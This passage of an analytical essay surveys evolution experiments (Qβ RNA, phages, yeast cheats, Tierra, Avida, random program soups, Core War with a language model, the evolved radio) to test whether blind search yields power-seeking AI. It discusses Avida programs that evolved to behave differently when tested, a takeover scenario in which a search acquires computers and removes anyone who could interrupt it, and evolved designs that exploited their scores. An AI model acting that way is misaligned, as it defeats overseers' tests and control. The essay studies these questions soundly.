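Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, and an enzyme called Qβ replicase copies it inside the bacterium. One of the virus's genes encodes part of this enzyme. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman's group at the University of Illinois purified the enzyme and found that it would copy the RNA in a test tube. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to the RNA if the only requirement were that it multiply as fast as possible.

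Each tube held a quarter of a millilitre of liquid with fresh enzyme and the building blocks of RNA. The researchers put viral RNA into the first tube, kept it at 35°C for 20 minutes, and moved 0.02 ml into the next tube. They did this 74 times, shortening the time in stages to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes. An RNA type that had made more copies by the end of that time had more molecules in the transferred drop. To keep pace with the dilution, the RNA had to multiply 12.5-fold in each tube, or about 3.6 doublings, which amounts to roughly 270 doublings over the whole series.

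After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the ninth, the full-length molecule had disappeared. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length.

A longer strand takes longer to copy. The researchers supplied the replicase and the tube held no cells to infect, so the RNA did not need the virus's genes for its coat and its part of the replicase. A molecule that lost these genes by accident was copied faster and left more copies. The survivors still needed the sequence that the replicase recognises, and *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* notes that the final RNA had kept this sequence but lost all three of the virus's genes.

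The final RNA gained no new ability, but it multiplied faster than its shorter length alone would explain. At 17% of the original length, it would have multiplied about 5.9 times as fast if the replicase enzyme had built RNA at the same pace. It multiplied 15 times as fast because the replicase also built RNA 2.6 times as quickly. Mills and colleagues took this as a sign that the short RNA interacted more efficiently with the replicase.

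Retellings of the experiment often exaggerate the loss. *Viruses and Evolution*, for example, reports that the genome shrank from 4,217 nucleotides to 218 in 74 generations, which would be a 95% loss. That doesn't match the original paper, and 218 nucleotides is probably the length of an RNA from later work.

Spiegelman's group also repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks the copying. After 25 rounds the RNA had three point mutations (changes to single letters) and resisted the chemical better than the original did, so the same procedure had produced a new trait when copying required one.

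### Viruses that use up their hosts

T4 is a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, multiplies inside the cell and then bursts it. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published an experiment in which T4 and its host lived in a large network of small wells, with regular transfers to fresh medium and some migration between wells. The viruses killed the bacteria in the wells they reached, and each transfer diluted the viruses left without hosts, so a lineage survived only if it reached new bacteria in time. In one version migrants came only from nearby wells, and in the other they could come from anywhere in the network.

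The researchers called the two kinds of virus that evolved "rapacious" and "prudent". Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when they shared hosts, but prudent viruses were more productive when each kind was grown alone. Evolution favoured rapacious viruses when migration was unrestricted and prudent ones when it was restricted.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a prudent virus alone in a well leaves 100 descendants and a rapacious one leaves 40. If both land in the same well, the rapacious virus still leaves 40, while the prudent one leaves only 5 because most of the hosts are dead before it can use them. Let $m$ be the chance that a prudent virus has to share its well with a rapacious one. On average it leaves

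$$100(1-m)+5m$$

descendants, which is more than 40 as long as $m$ is below about 0.63. Unrestricted migration raises $m$, because a rapacious virus can turn up anywhere. When migrants come only from next door, a prudent virus mostly shares its well with its own relatives.

Restricted migration also hurts rapacious viruses directly. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes how virulent parasites "self-shade" by infecting nearby hosts so quickly that most infected hosts soon have only infected neighbours. If the parasites cannot travel far, they have nowhere left to spread. With free migration, some reach uninfected hosts elsewhere and avoid most of this disadvantage.

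The genetic difference between the two kinds of virus can be very small. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, traced rapacity in T4 to mutations in a single gene, *rI*. Normally *rI* helps the virus delay bursting its cell when more viruses attack from outside, which gives it time to build more offspring. A mutant without a working copy bursts the cell promptly. Rapacity here came from losing a restraint, much as a tumour cell becomes more dangerous when it loses p53.

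Restraint, like greed, can evolve through a single mutation. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes an experiment that grew a different virus on agar plates for 550 generations while preserving its spatial arrangement. A single change in the virus's coat protein made it attach to bacteria more slowly, without changing how long it took to burst them or how many new viruses each burst released. The mutant cleared larger patches of bacteria and produced more virus per unit of area. *Social Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán, 2020) explains that the delay gave the bacteria more time to multiply before the virus infected them.

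But dividing a population into patches does not guarantee restraint. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) set up 24 networks of 12 wells and seeded them with strains of another virus that killed their hosts in about 29 or 37 minutes. After three transfers, or around 20 virus generations, fast killers (about 28 minutes) had won wherever hosts were scarcest, even if each well had started with a single strain. Slower killers (about 31 minutes) did best where hosts were less scarce and each well held one strain.

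This is weaker evidence against Kerr's result than it looks, because Leggett and colleagues pooled all the wells of a network at every transfer, so no virus was confined to its neighbourhood. They also selected among existing strains, and they acknowledge that this choice of strains constrained the outcome. In these strains, fast killing happened to go with poor transmission to new hosts, so the fast killers were, in a sense, prudent as well.

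Restraint can evolve even without patches. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes an earlier experiment with the virus lambda in well-mixed cultures. Virulent strains spread early in the epidemic, while there were plenty of uninfected bacteria. As infection became more common, selection began to favour latent strains, which sit in the host's chromosome and multiply when the host does. The virus in Leggett's experiment has to kill its host to spread, so it couldn't have evolved restraint this way.

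### Yeast that live on their neighbours' sugar

Baker's yeast grows best on simple sugars such as glucose. Most strains use sucrose by making an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into glucose and fructose outside the cell membrane. Making invertase uses resources, and other cells can take up much of the sugar it releases. A cell that makes no invertase can therefore live off those that do, and biologists call such cells *cheats*.

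Duncan Greig and Michael Travisano (2004) compared a normal yeast strain with a cheat that was identical except that it lacked *SUC2*, the gene for invertase. They grew the cells at different densities. The cheat did worse than the normal strain in sparse populations and better in crowded ones, where it had more neighbours to supply it with sugar.

Jeff Gore and colleagues (2009) then asked why cheats don't take over completely in a well-mixed culture. They found that about 99% of the glucose and fructose diffuses away from the cell that made it. But producers and cheats each increased when they were rare, and the cultures settled into a mixture of both.

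Their explanation depends on how growth responds to sugar. Let $f$ be the fraction of cells that make the enzyme, $\varepsilon$ the share of sugar that a producer keeps, and $c$ the cost of making the enzyme. In their model the growth of a producer and of a cheat are

$$[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)f\,]^{\alpha}-c \qquad\text{and}\qquad [(1-\varepsilon)f\,]^{\alpha}.$$

If growth were proportional to sugar, $\alpha$ would be 1 and the difference in growth between cooperators and cheats would be $\varepsilon-c$, whatever the proportion of each. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, cheats would take over completely whenever $c$ exceeded 0.01.

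In fact, yeast gains a lot from the first traces of sugar and much less from further amounts, and an $\alpha$ of about 0.15 fits this well. A lone producer among cheats then gets $0.01^{0.15}$, or about 0.50, before subtracting its cost. That is half of what it would get in a population of only producers, while the cheats around it get almost nothing. When every cell makes the enzyme, the extra 1% adds only about 0.0015, so a cheat does better by avoiding the cost. With a cost of 0.02, the two types do equally well when about 4% of the cells are producers. The cheats stop spreading at that point because too few producers are left to supply them with sugar.

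This doesn't happen with every cheat. Domingo-Calap and colleagues describe a pair of virus strains, one of which exploits proteins that the other makes when both infect the same cell. The cheat can also reproduce without the other strain, and it does better than the other strain whichever is more common. It should therefore drive the other strain extinct, even though a population made up only of the other strain would do best. Defective viruses, by contrast, cannot reproduce without a complete virus in the same cell, so they can never fully replace the viruses they exploit.

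Researchers can also change which type multiplies more by growing the types together instead of separately. *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* describes a virus that researchers engineered to make an enzyme that strips the protective capsule from bacteria. The engineered virus multiplied more than an ordinary virus when the two grew in separate cultures, but less when they grew together, because the ordinary virus could then use the enzyme without making it.

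The balance in yeast does not protect the population either. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations* explains that a repeatedly diluted yeast culture needs a minimum starting density to survive, because sparse cells cannot make enough glucose for one another. Live Science's *Freeloading Yeast Make Unstable Communities* reports that cheats in this work could reach 90% of the population, and that an environmental shock could then kill all the yeast.

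The word "cheat" can also make these cells sound more harmful than they are. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that mixed populations could grow more than populations of only producers. One reason is that yeast turns sugar into new cells less efficiently when sugar is abundant.

It is also unclear how often yeast cheats occur outside the laboratory. *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) puts them at about a tenth of strains. But when Bozdag and Greig examined 110 strains from natural habitats for *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (2014), every strain made invertase, so none was a cheat. This is one of the few cases where researchers have counted how often a form of exploitation seen in the laboratory occurs in the wild. Greig and Travisano had proposed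 that selection for cheating explained the variation in invertase genes among yeasts. The later survey suggests that differences in local sucrose availability may explain it instead.

### What limits copying

These experiments all use random variation and differential copying, yet they produce very different winners. In Spiegelman's tubes, the RNA was supplied with its enzyme and building blocks but had limited time to copy, so it lost its genes. T4 was limited by the supply of hosts. The viruses that used the hosts first won where viruses could travel anywhere, but where travel was restricted, those that left some hosts alive for later did better. In yeast, the outcome depends on how many producers are nearby. What limits copying is a much better guide than the mere presence of selection to whether a search will produce resource-grabbing, restraint or simplification.

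A defender of the claim that power-seeking comes from search can object that the short RNA in the RNA example won by monopolising the replicase. While a replicase molecule is copying a short RNA, it cannot copy a long one, so on this view fast copying is itself a way of capturing a resource.

The enzyme built the final RNA 2.6 times as quickly as the original, so the tube's building blocks also went into RNA 2.6 times as quickly. Mills and colleagues pointed out that the short molecules bound very strongly to the replicase and so might be useful for interfering with the virus. Other researchers call the small, fast-copying RNAs that appear with this enzyme "RNA parasites", according to *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors*. Shortened genomes can be parasitic in living cells, too. Domingo-Calap and colleagues recount that when researchers repeatedly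 grew the virus f1 with many viruses per bacterium, mutants missing more than 70% of the genome accumulated quickly. These mutants copied faster because they were short, and they depended on complete viruses for the proteins they no longer made.

So the objection is correct about the tube. The short RNA is a control-seeking outcome, and the loss of its genes is no defence.

But this objection is weaker than it seems. In the tube, as in a crowded habitat, nearly any successful replicator would have used materials that another could have used. This result was almost guaranteed, and calling it power-seeking doesn't help us predict what else the winner can do.

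The worry about AI concerns power in Carlsmith's broader sense, meaning whatever is useful for many different aims. By that standard, the RNA became less powerful as it took over. The original virus could enter a bacterium, make its part of the replicase and spread to other cells. The short RNA could do none of this, and it could monopolise the enzyme only while somebody kept supplying it. The yeast cheats similarly depend on their neighbours. A system that needs others to supply it can still do a lot of damage, as the f1 mutants do to complete viruses, but cutting off the supply stops it.

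## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

The short RNA in Spiegelman's tubes needed a steady supply of an enzyme it did not make. Researchers have also built worlds in computer memory where programs copy themselves. These programs are easier to study than RNA or microbes because anyone can read their instructions one by one and see exactly how a program comes to use a neighbour's processor. Tierra is the best known of these worlds, and Müller, Szathmáry and Steels draw on it in their warning about AI systems that can evolve.

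### How Tierra runs

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray explains that memory in Tierra stands in for living space and processor time for energy. The memory, or "soup", usually holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor and a block of memory that no other program can overwrite. The processors take turns running.

The 80-instruction ancestor only copies itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a second block of that size. Its copying routine then copies the instructions into the new block one at a time. The ancestor releases the block as an independent program with its own processor and starts on the next copy. The first copy takes 839 steps (executed instructions) and later ones take 813, because the ancestor measures itself only once. After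 about 400,000 steps, the soup holds some 375 programs and is full enough for the reaper to start deleting them.

Random errors supply the variation. The system flips one bit in the soup about every 10,000 steps, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Instructions also occasionally misfire, so an instruction to add one might add two.

In ordinary machine code, almost any change like this breaks the program. Ray avoided the problem with a language of only 32 instructions, in which programs locate code by *templates*, short patterns made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction. A call to the copying routine gives a pattern instead of an address, and the system searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern and continues from there. The search can extend beyond the program's own block, so if a program has lost a routine, its call can reach a neighbour's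 copy within the search limit, generally 200 to 400 instructions.

### From parasites to cheats

One wrong bit is enough to produce a parasite. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. An error in instruction 42 turns the first pattern into the second, so the mutant finds an end marker in the middle of its code, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and copies only those. Its offspring have no copying routine. When one of them calls the routine, the system finds the 1100 pattern in a neighbour and runs the neighbour's code.

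Parasitism in Tierra could begin as a measuring error rather than develop by small improvements. Selection kept the result because a parasite has little more than half as much to copy as its host. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, puts the parasite's copying speed at almost twice its host's.

Parasites cannot take over completely, for much the same reason as yeast cheats. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a host's copying routine to use it. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles. In one experiment with mutation switched off, Ray started a soup with 20 host types of different sizes, and only the eight smallest were left after 30 million steps. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mix, 16 types were left, counting the parasite. The parasite seems to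 have prevented a few host types from crowding out the rest.

Some hosts of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. Parasites kept appearing in soups that these hosts dominated, but they failed to spread. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite overcame this resistance. It differed from the original parasite only in that seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced a single one. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant host, and none could invade.

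The hyper-parasite gained control of the parasites. It is 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differs from it in 19 of them, and two changes give it this control. At the end of an ordinary copying routine, a parasite's processor returns to the parasite. The hyper-parasite's routine instead sends the processor into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop. Unlike the ancestor's loop, this one measures the hyper-parasite again after every copy, so the processor replaces the parasite's location and length in its registers with the hyper-parasite's and makes hyper-parasites from then on.

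Lehman and colleagues call the parasite's method *informational* parasitism and the hyper-parasite's *energy* parasitism. Of the two, only the hyper-parasite takes another program's processor.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left the soup full of close relatives. In these conditions, groups of cooperating programs evolved. One type, 61 instructions long, can copy itself only if a similar program lies just before it in memory. To measure itself, it jumps to a pattern at the end of that neighbour and runs on from there into its own beginning. This arrangement probably spread because it allowed shorter code. These programs had cut their templates from four instructions to three, which left only eight possible patterns, and jumping into each other's code let them use some patterns twice.

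Cheats then invaded the groups. A cheat of 27 instructions sits between two cooperating programs, captures the processor as it passes from one to the other, and loads its own location and length into the registers. The sequence from ancestor to cheats took about a billion steps.

Tierra is the clearest case of an optimizer that is not an agent producing programs that seize computing resources. Nobody scored the programs for parasitism, and no program contains anything like a model of its neighbours or a plan for dealing with them. The programs that seize resources do so only because they lack a return instruction and have a few instructions that reset the registers.

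But the parasites depended on a language in which programs can run each other's code. The control that evolved is also narrow, because a hyper-parasite can capture another program's processor only when that program runs the hyper-parasite's code.

### Sharing out processor time by size

Ray studied Tierra's ecology in detail only in soups that favoured small programs. This matters because the setting that controls whether selection favours long or short programs also determines much of a parasite's advantage.

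The setting makes the length of a program's turn proportional to $s^p$, where $s$ is the size of its reserved block and $p$ is a number that the experimenter chooses. A program normally reserves exactly as much as its code needs. If it runs about $k$ steps for each instruction it copies, then the number of turns it needs to make one copy is proportional to

$$\frac{k\,s}{s^p}=k\,s^{1-p}.$$

When $p$ is 0, every turn has the same length and small programs copy faster. Assuming the same $k$, a parasite of 45 instructions then needs about 56% as many turns as a host of 80. When $p$ is 1, both need the same number of turns, and when $p$ is 2, the parasite needs about 1.8 times as many as its host.

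The size of the evolved programs depended on the setting. When it favoured small programs, they shrank to a limit of 22 instructions in some runs and 27 or 30 in others. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times as efficiently as the ancestor. When the setting favoured large programs, they usually stopped growing in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one run they grew past 23,000 with no apparent limit. One program of that size would occupy more than a third of a standard soup.

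In the neutral setting, programs stayed at 80-odd instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within a million or two steps. Ray had not yet seen any of these communities shrink back or grow much larger.

The memory that a successful program occupied therefore varied about a thousandfold, depending on how the experimenter allotted time. Every run included random error and competition. Someone who saw only the runs that favoured small programs might have concluded that evolution in a computer favours using little memory, while the opposite run would have suggested that it favours taking as much as possible.

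One program exploited a loophole in the allotment rule. Ray examined it at the end of a run of fifteen billion steps, in which the length of a program's turn equaled the size of its reserved block of memory. The program's code was 36 instructions long, but it reserved space for 72 and so got twice as much processor time. One instruction doubled its measured length just before it reserved memory. Its copying loop then had to count down twice as fast, or it would also have copied the 36 instructions beyond its end.

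That adjustment raised the number of steps per copied instruction from five to six (the ancestor used ten). But with twice the processor time, six steps took only as long as three normally would, so the program copied about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without the trick. The trick works like a scoring exploit, although Tierra has no score. The rule measured a program's size by the memory it reserved, so the program gained processor time by reserving memory it didn't need. Unlike the radio that passed for an oscillator, the program also took a real resource from its neighbours, so this counts as a control-seeking outcome too.

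### Avida and its rewards for logic

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida in 1993, and it became the most widely used system of this kind. It too begins with a hand-written program that copies itself with errors. But each program has a private memory, so it cannot run its neighbour's code as Tierra's parasites do. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* describes a typical set-up, in which the programs occupy a grid of 3,600 cells, with at most one program per cell. Once the grid is full, each new copy replaces the program in the cell where it is placed.

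The larger difference is that researchers using Avida reward tasks of their own choosing with extra processor time (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, 2013). The usual tasks are nine logical operations on numbers from the environment. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), each of the two easiest operations doubles the number that sets a program's share of processor time, and the hardest, which checks whether two numbers are equal, multiplies it by 32. A program that could do all nine would multiply it by $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. Avida falls between breeder selection and unsupervised selection because the programs copy themselves, but people choose which tasks to reward.

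With rewards of that size, selection favours programs that can do logic. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment by Richard Lenski's group in which the hardest operation evolved in about half the populations, by a different route each time. Whether these programs were taking resources depends on how strictly we define the phrase. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* defines Avida's unit of time as an average of 30 steps per program, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. The programs that do logic displace their neighbours, but they don't control other programs, and they got their larger share by doing the tasks the researchers had chosen to reward.

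Avida also has parasites, but the experimenters built them in. A parasite lives inside a host and uses part of its processor time. It can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logical tasks. Selection therefore favours hosts whose tasks differ from the parasite's, and then parasites that can perform the new tasks. Predators use an attack instruction that kills a neighbour and takes some of its resources. Programs acquire this instruction by mutation, but only because the researchers included it in the language. Fortuna and colleagues add that, under the right conditions, parasitism can evolve into a relationship that benefits both sides.

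Avida therefore shows that selection keeps and refines theft once theft is possible, while Tierra remains the better evidence that theft can arise without anyone providing for it. Private memory in Avida may explain the difference, which would fit the way Tierra's first parasites arose, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this.

Ofria once tried to stop programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Lehman and colleagues report that programs evolved to behave differently in the test environment, so they passed the test and then copied themselves faster outside it.

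### Copying programs that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that someone wrote to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with a soup of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. In its programming language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move a reading or writing position, add or subtract one, copy a byte, or loop.

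In each round, the computer joins randomly chosen strings in pairs, runs each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, splits it back into two strings and returns them to the soup. The experiment has no score and no reaper, and the number of strings never changes. A string can copy itself only by writing over its partner.

The team could not easily recognise copying programs by sight, so they measured how much more the soup could be compressed than its byte frequencies alone would allow. A soup full of near-identical programs compresses much better than random bytes. By this measure, copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

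A takeover could come from a lucky start, with a working copier already among the random strings. To check, the researchers did another 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds each, and copiers took over in three of them. They also put one hand-written copier into a random soup, and it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. Most new copiers disappeared even though the soup had no defences against them. About half the time, a copier is the second string in its pair, so the first string's code runs before it and may destroy it.

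Switching off random mutation made little difference. In one version with no mutation and a pairing order fixed in advance, copiers still took over in about half the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

Two members of that team later helped revise this conclusion. Compression reveals a copier only after it has spread, so it cannot distinguish when the first copier appeared from when it took over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test that runs a single program against random strings through five successive rounds of copying and counts how many of the program's bytes survive. This let them count how many programs each kind of search goes through before finding its first copier.

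| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs rewrite each other in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one extra useful byte value among the instructions | 94,000 |

Rewriting in the soup finds copiers more efficiently than blind sampling with all bytes equally likely, but much less efficiently than blind sampling from a better mixture of bytes. This also holds when strings change gradually. If each byte has a 1 in 200 chance of changing per round, which is near the low end of the rates in the soup, finding a copier takes 1.9 million programs with the best mixture and 950 million with all bytes equally likely. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way of finding copiers.

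But copiers can take over only if strings interact. If every string changed on its own, copiers would keep appearing but none would spread. The team also ran soups in which they cancelled any interaction that joined copied fragments beyond a set level of complexity. Copiers still appeared but did not take over.

The word "search" tends to blur the origin of self-copying programs with their later overwriting of other programs. The first self-copying program in such a soup arises by chance, because natural selection cannot begin until something copies itself. Overwriting comes afterwards and depends on programs having access to each other's memory. It is also weaker evidence of power-seeking than it sounds, because the soup has no empty space, so a program cannot copy itself without destroying another.

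Whether copiers appear also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth, an older language, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. On a simulated Z80, a real microprocessor, several kinds of copier replaced one another in waves. Early ones wrote to their partner through the processor's stack, and later ones used its instructions for copying whole chunks of memory. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no copier appeared in billions of executions. The shortest copier the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a variant they designed to allow shorter ones. When they planted a copier in the soup of either language, its descendants often took over. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length a copier needs is much of the reason none appeared, but not all of it.

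These experiments give us actual rates, which natural history could not. The rates range from nearly every run to none, even though none of the experiments used a score and their procedures were nearly the same.

### Core War with a language model

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is an ancestor of all these systems. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells. Any warrior can read, overwrite or execute any cell, and the aim is to be the last one running. A warrior usually wins by placing an illegal instruction where an opponent is about to execute it. According to Fortuna and colleagues, Steen Rasmussen added mutation to a version of the game shortly before Tierra, but this version produced too many unstable programs to be useful for experiments. Tierra solved this partly by protecting programs from being overwritten.

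In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) returned to the original game but used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to modify the warriors instead of flipping bits at random. They gave the model a short manual and an existing warrior, and asked it to change the code in ways that might improve it. The search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how much memory it used and how many parallel threads it started. Random mutation would also work in principle, but most random changes in the warriors' programming language produce nonsense.

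In a battle of $N$ warriors lasting $\mathcal{T}$ time steps, the warriors still running at each step share $N/\mathcal{T}$ points equally. With two warriors, each scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one disables the other after a fraction $x$ of the battle, it collects $x$ points before that moment and $2(1-x)$ after it, for a total of

$$x+2(1-x)=2-x,$$

and the loser gets $x$. A quick kill is therefore worth almost twice as much as peaceful survival. Disabling rivals is what the researchers asked for, and a warrior that does it is carrying out its task.

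The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied with 283 (96%) of the human warriors and defeated 89% outright. A set of eight warriors that the model wrote without evolution defeated 22%. This comparison somewhat favors evolution because it sets 294 specialists against eight attempts. The specialists also generalized poorly, each defeating or tying with only about 28% of the human warriors on average.

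In the main experiment, each new warrior faced all the earlier winners in its line. The researchers ran the experiment 96 times from different starting warriors. Over successive rounds, the winners did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before. One of the best defeated 80% of them. The winners from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, although their code did not.

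This convergence was weak and showed up only statistically across many runs, so it gives limited support to the idea that search leads to the same aggressive strategy wherever it starts. Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against 317 human warriors. Warriors that beat nearly everyone have similar lists whatever methods they use, so some of the convergence may only reflect improvement. All the runs also used the same game and the same score, so they are not evidence about what would happen with a different game or score.

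The warriors that did best started many threads and touched rather little memory. Extra threads help because an opponent has to stop every one of them. They don't bring extra processor time, because the game executes one instruction per warrior in each step, however many threads it has. Among warriors with few threads, those that spread across more memory did better. So even in a game about controlling a computer, the search mostly favoured warriors that were hard to kill, and occupying memory was the second-best strategy.

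Because this study uses a language model, it is uncertain evidence about search without an agent. The loop that keeps the winners has no goals, but the model had learned from human writing, and the researchers told it to look for improvements. If it suggests an attack, the idea may come from what people have written about attacks. Tierra's bit flips don't draw on human writing, so its parasites are better evidence, even though they are much less capable.

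### The link between resources and copies

In Tierra, a program needs memory to hold its offspring and processor time to fill that memory, and both are limited. Any change that gets a program more of these resources, without an offsetting disadvantage, also gets it more descendants. The resources were therefore useful for reproduction, which selection acts on, even before the first parasite evolved. The random soups have a cruder version of the same link, since a program can copy itself only into another program's memory. In Avida, researchers reward programs with extra processor time, which the programs can use for copying. Core War's warriors don't need to reproduce, but the scoring directly rewards eliminating rivals.

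Unlike programs that copy themselves, candidates in a genetic algorithm with an engineer's score rely on the surrounding program to copy them. Stealing resources therefore gains a candidate more copies only if it also raises that candidate's score.

The two arrangements can be combined. Ray proposed inserting pieces of useful software into Tierra's programs and allotting them processor time according to how well the software worked. These programs would do useful work but still copy themselves, so they could gain descendants either by doing the work better or by capturing a neighbour's processor. Tierra gives good reason to expect capture if the neighbour's code is within reach, but not in a search where the candidates play no part in their own copying and gain no advantage from more memory.

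## Case reports of evolved designs that exploit flaws in their tests

Genetic algorithms are a better test than Tierra of whether power-seeking comes from search itself, because an engineer can choose a score that doesn't reward taking resources. Most of the evidence is case reports, in which researchers describe a single evolved design that surprised them.

### The radio that scored as an oscillator

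The circuit that turned out to be a radio is probably the most famous of these designs. An oscillator produces a signal that rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast it drains. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a board on which a computer connected ten transistors through programmable switches. The genetic algorithm tested every candidate as a real circuit on this board.

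The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and each circuit's score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\bigr).$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency over 20 readings, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of those readings, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the bracket rewards a frequency near the target. Circuits at or below 60 cycles per second scored only $a$, because they might just be picking up mains hum.

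Layzell first rewarded only oscillation, but randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve. He then rewarded any output, even noise, which got the search started but also let a circuit score points by amplifying whatever signal it picked up.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with a frequency within 1% of the target and an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The readings took 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

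Popular accounts make the evolved radio sound more impressive than it was. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes a reliable sine wave, almost indistinguishable from a human-designed oscillator's, and a circuit that had "hijacked" its neighbours' signals. The actual signal was weak and unstable, the neighbouring computers lost nothing, and half of the runs produced what Layzell wanted.

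### What Bostrom drew from the radio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells the story in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of AI that surpasses human intelligence. He uses it in replying to people who think AI would be safe if built as a tool with no goals of its own. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, quotes Holden Karnofsky's version of the proposal. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't make anybody drive it. Karnofsky argues that programmers can nearly always separate working out the best action from carrying it out.

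Bostrom answers that a powerful tool would probably work by search. The programmer would define success, and the software would look for anything that meets the definition. It might find a disastrous solution that meets the definition, and people might then carry it out. If the software also planned its own search, a good plan might begin by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt. Bostrom says present-day searches are too weak to find such plans.

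The radio is good evidence for the danger of unintended solutions, because the search used signals from the room's computers, which nobody had listed among the available parts. It doesn't support the worry about a search that plans its own operation, because Layzell's genetic algorithm had no step at which it could plan anything, and a circuit that gave the algorithm more computing time would have scored no higher.

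The reading group asked whether a strong enough search process amounts to a goal. In its notes, the group considered a tool that describes the likely consequences of a user's plan. The tool picks an apt description from a vast number of possible ones, but it picks for accuracy, not for the description's effect. The group concluded that finding an apt output in a large space isn't enough to make a system dangerous. This seems right, and it means that the radio illustrates the power of blind search but is little evidence of what other searches will find.

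According to Bird and Layzell, their evolved circuits used the oscilloscope monitoring the board as a connection to ground and did not work without it. In a simulation, an ordinary resistor did the same job. Bostrom also writes that the circuits "sensed" whether someone was monitoring the board with an oscilloscope, which makes an electrical dependence sound like a response to being watched.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the circuit got it working again, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge. These dependences made the circuits fragile, which we would not expect of a design that had gained power over its surroundings.

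### Thompson's chip did its job

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose components a computer can rewire. The task was to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

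The population was 50 configurations of 1,800 bits each. A configuration scored well if its average output voltage during one tone differed greatly from its average during the other. Thompson had to correct this score because, when a circuit passed its input directly to its output, the measuring equipment read about 0.7% higher for the slow tone than for the fast one. Without the correction, this difference was enough to trap the search in useless circuits that copied their input.

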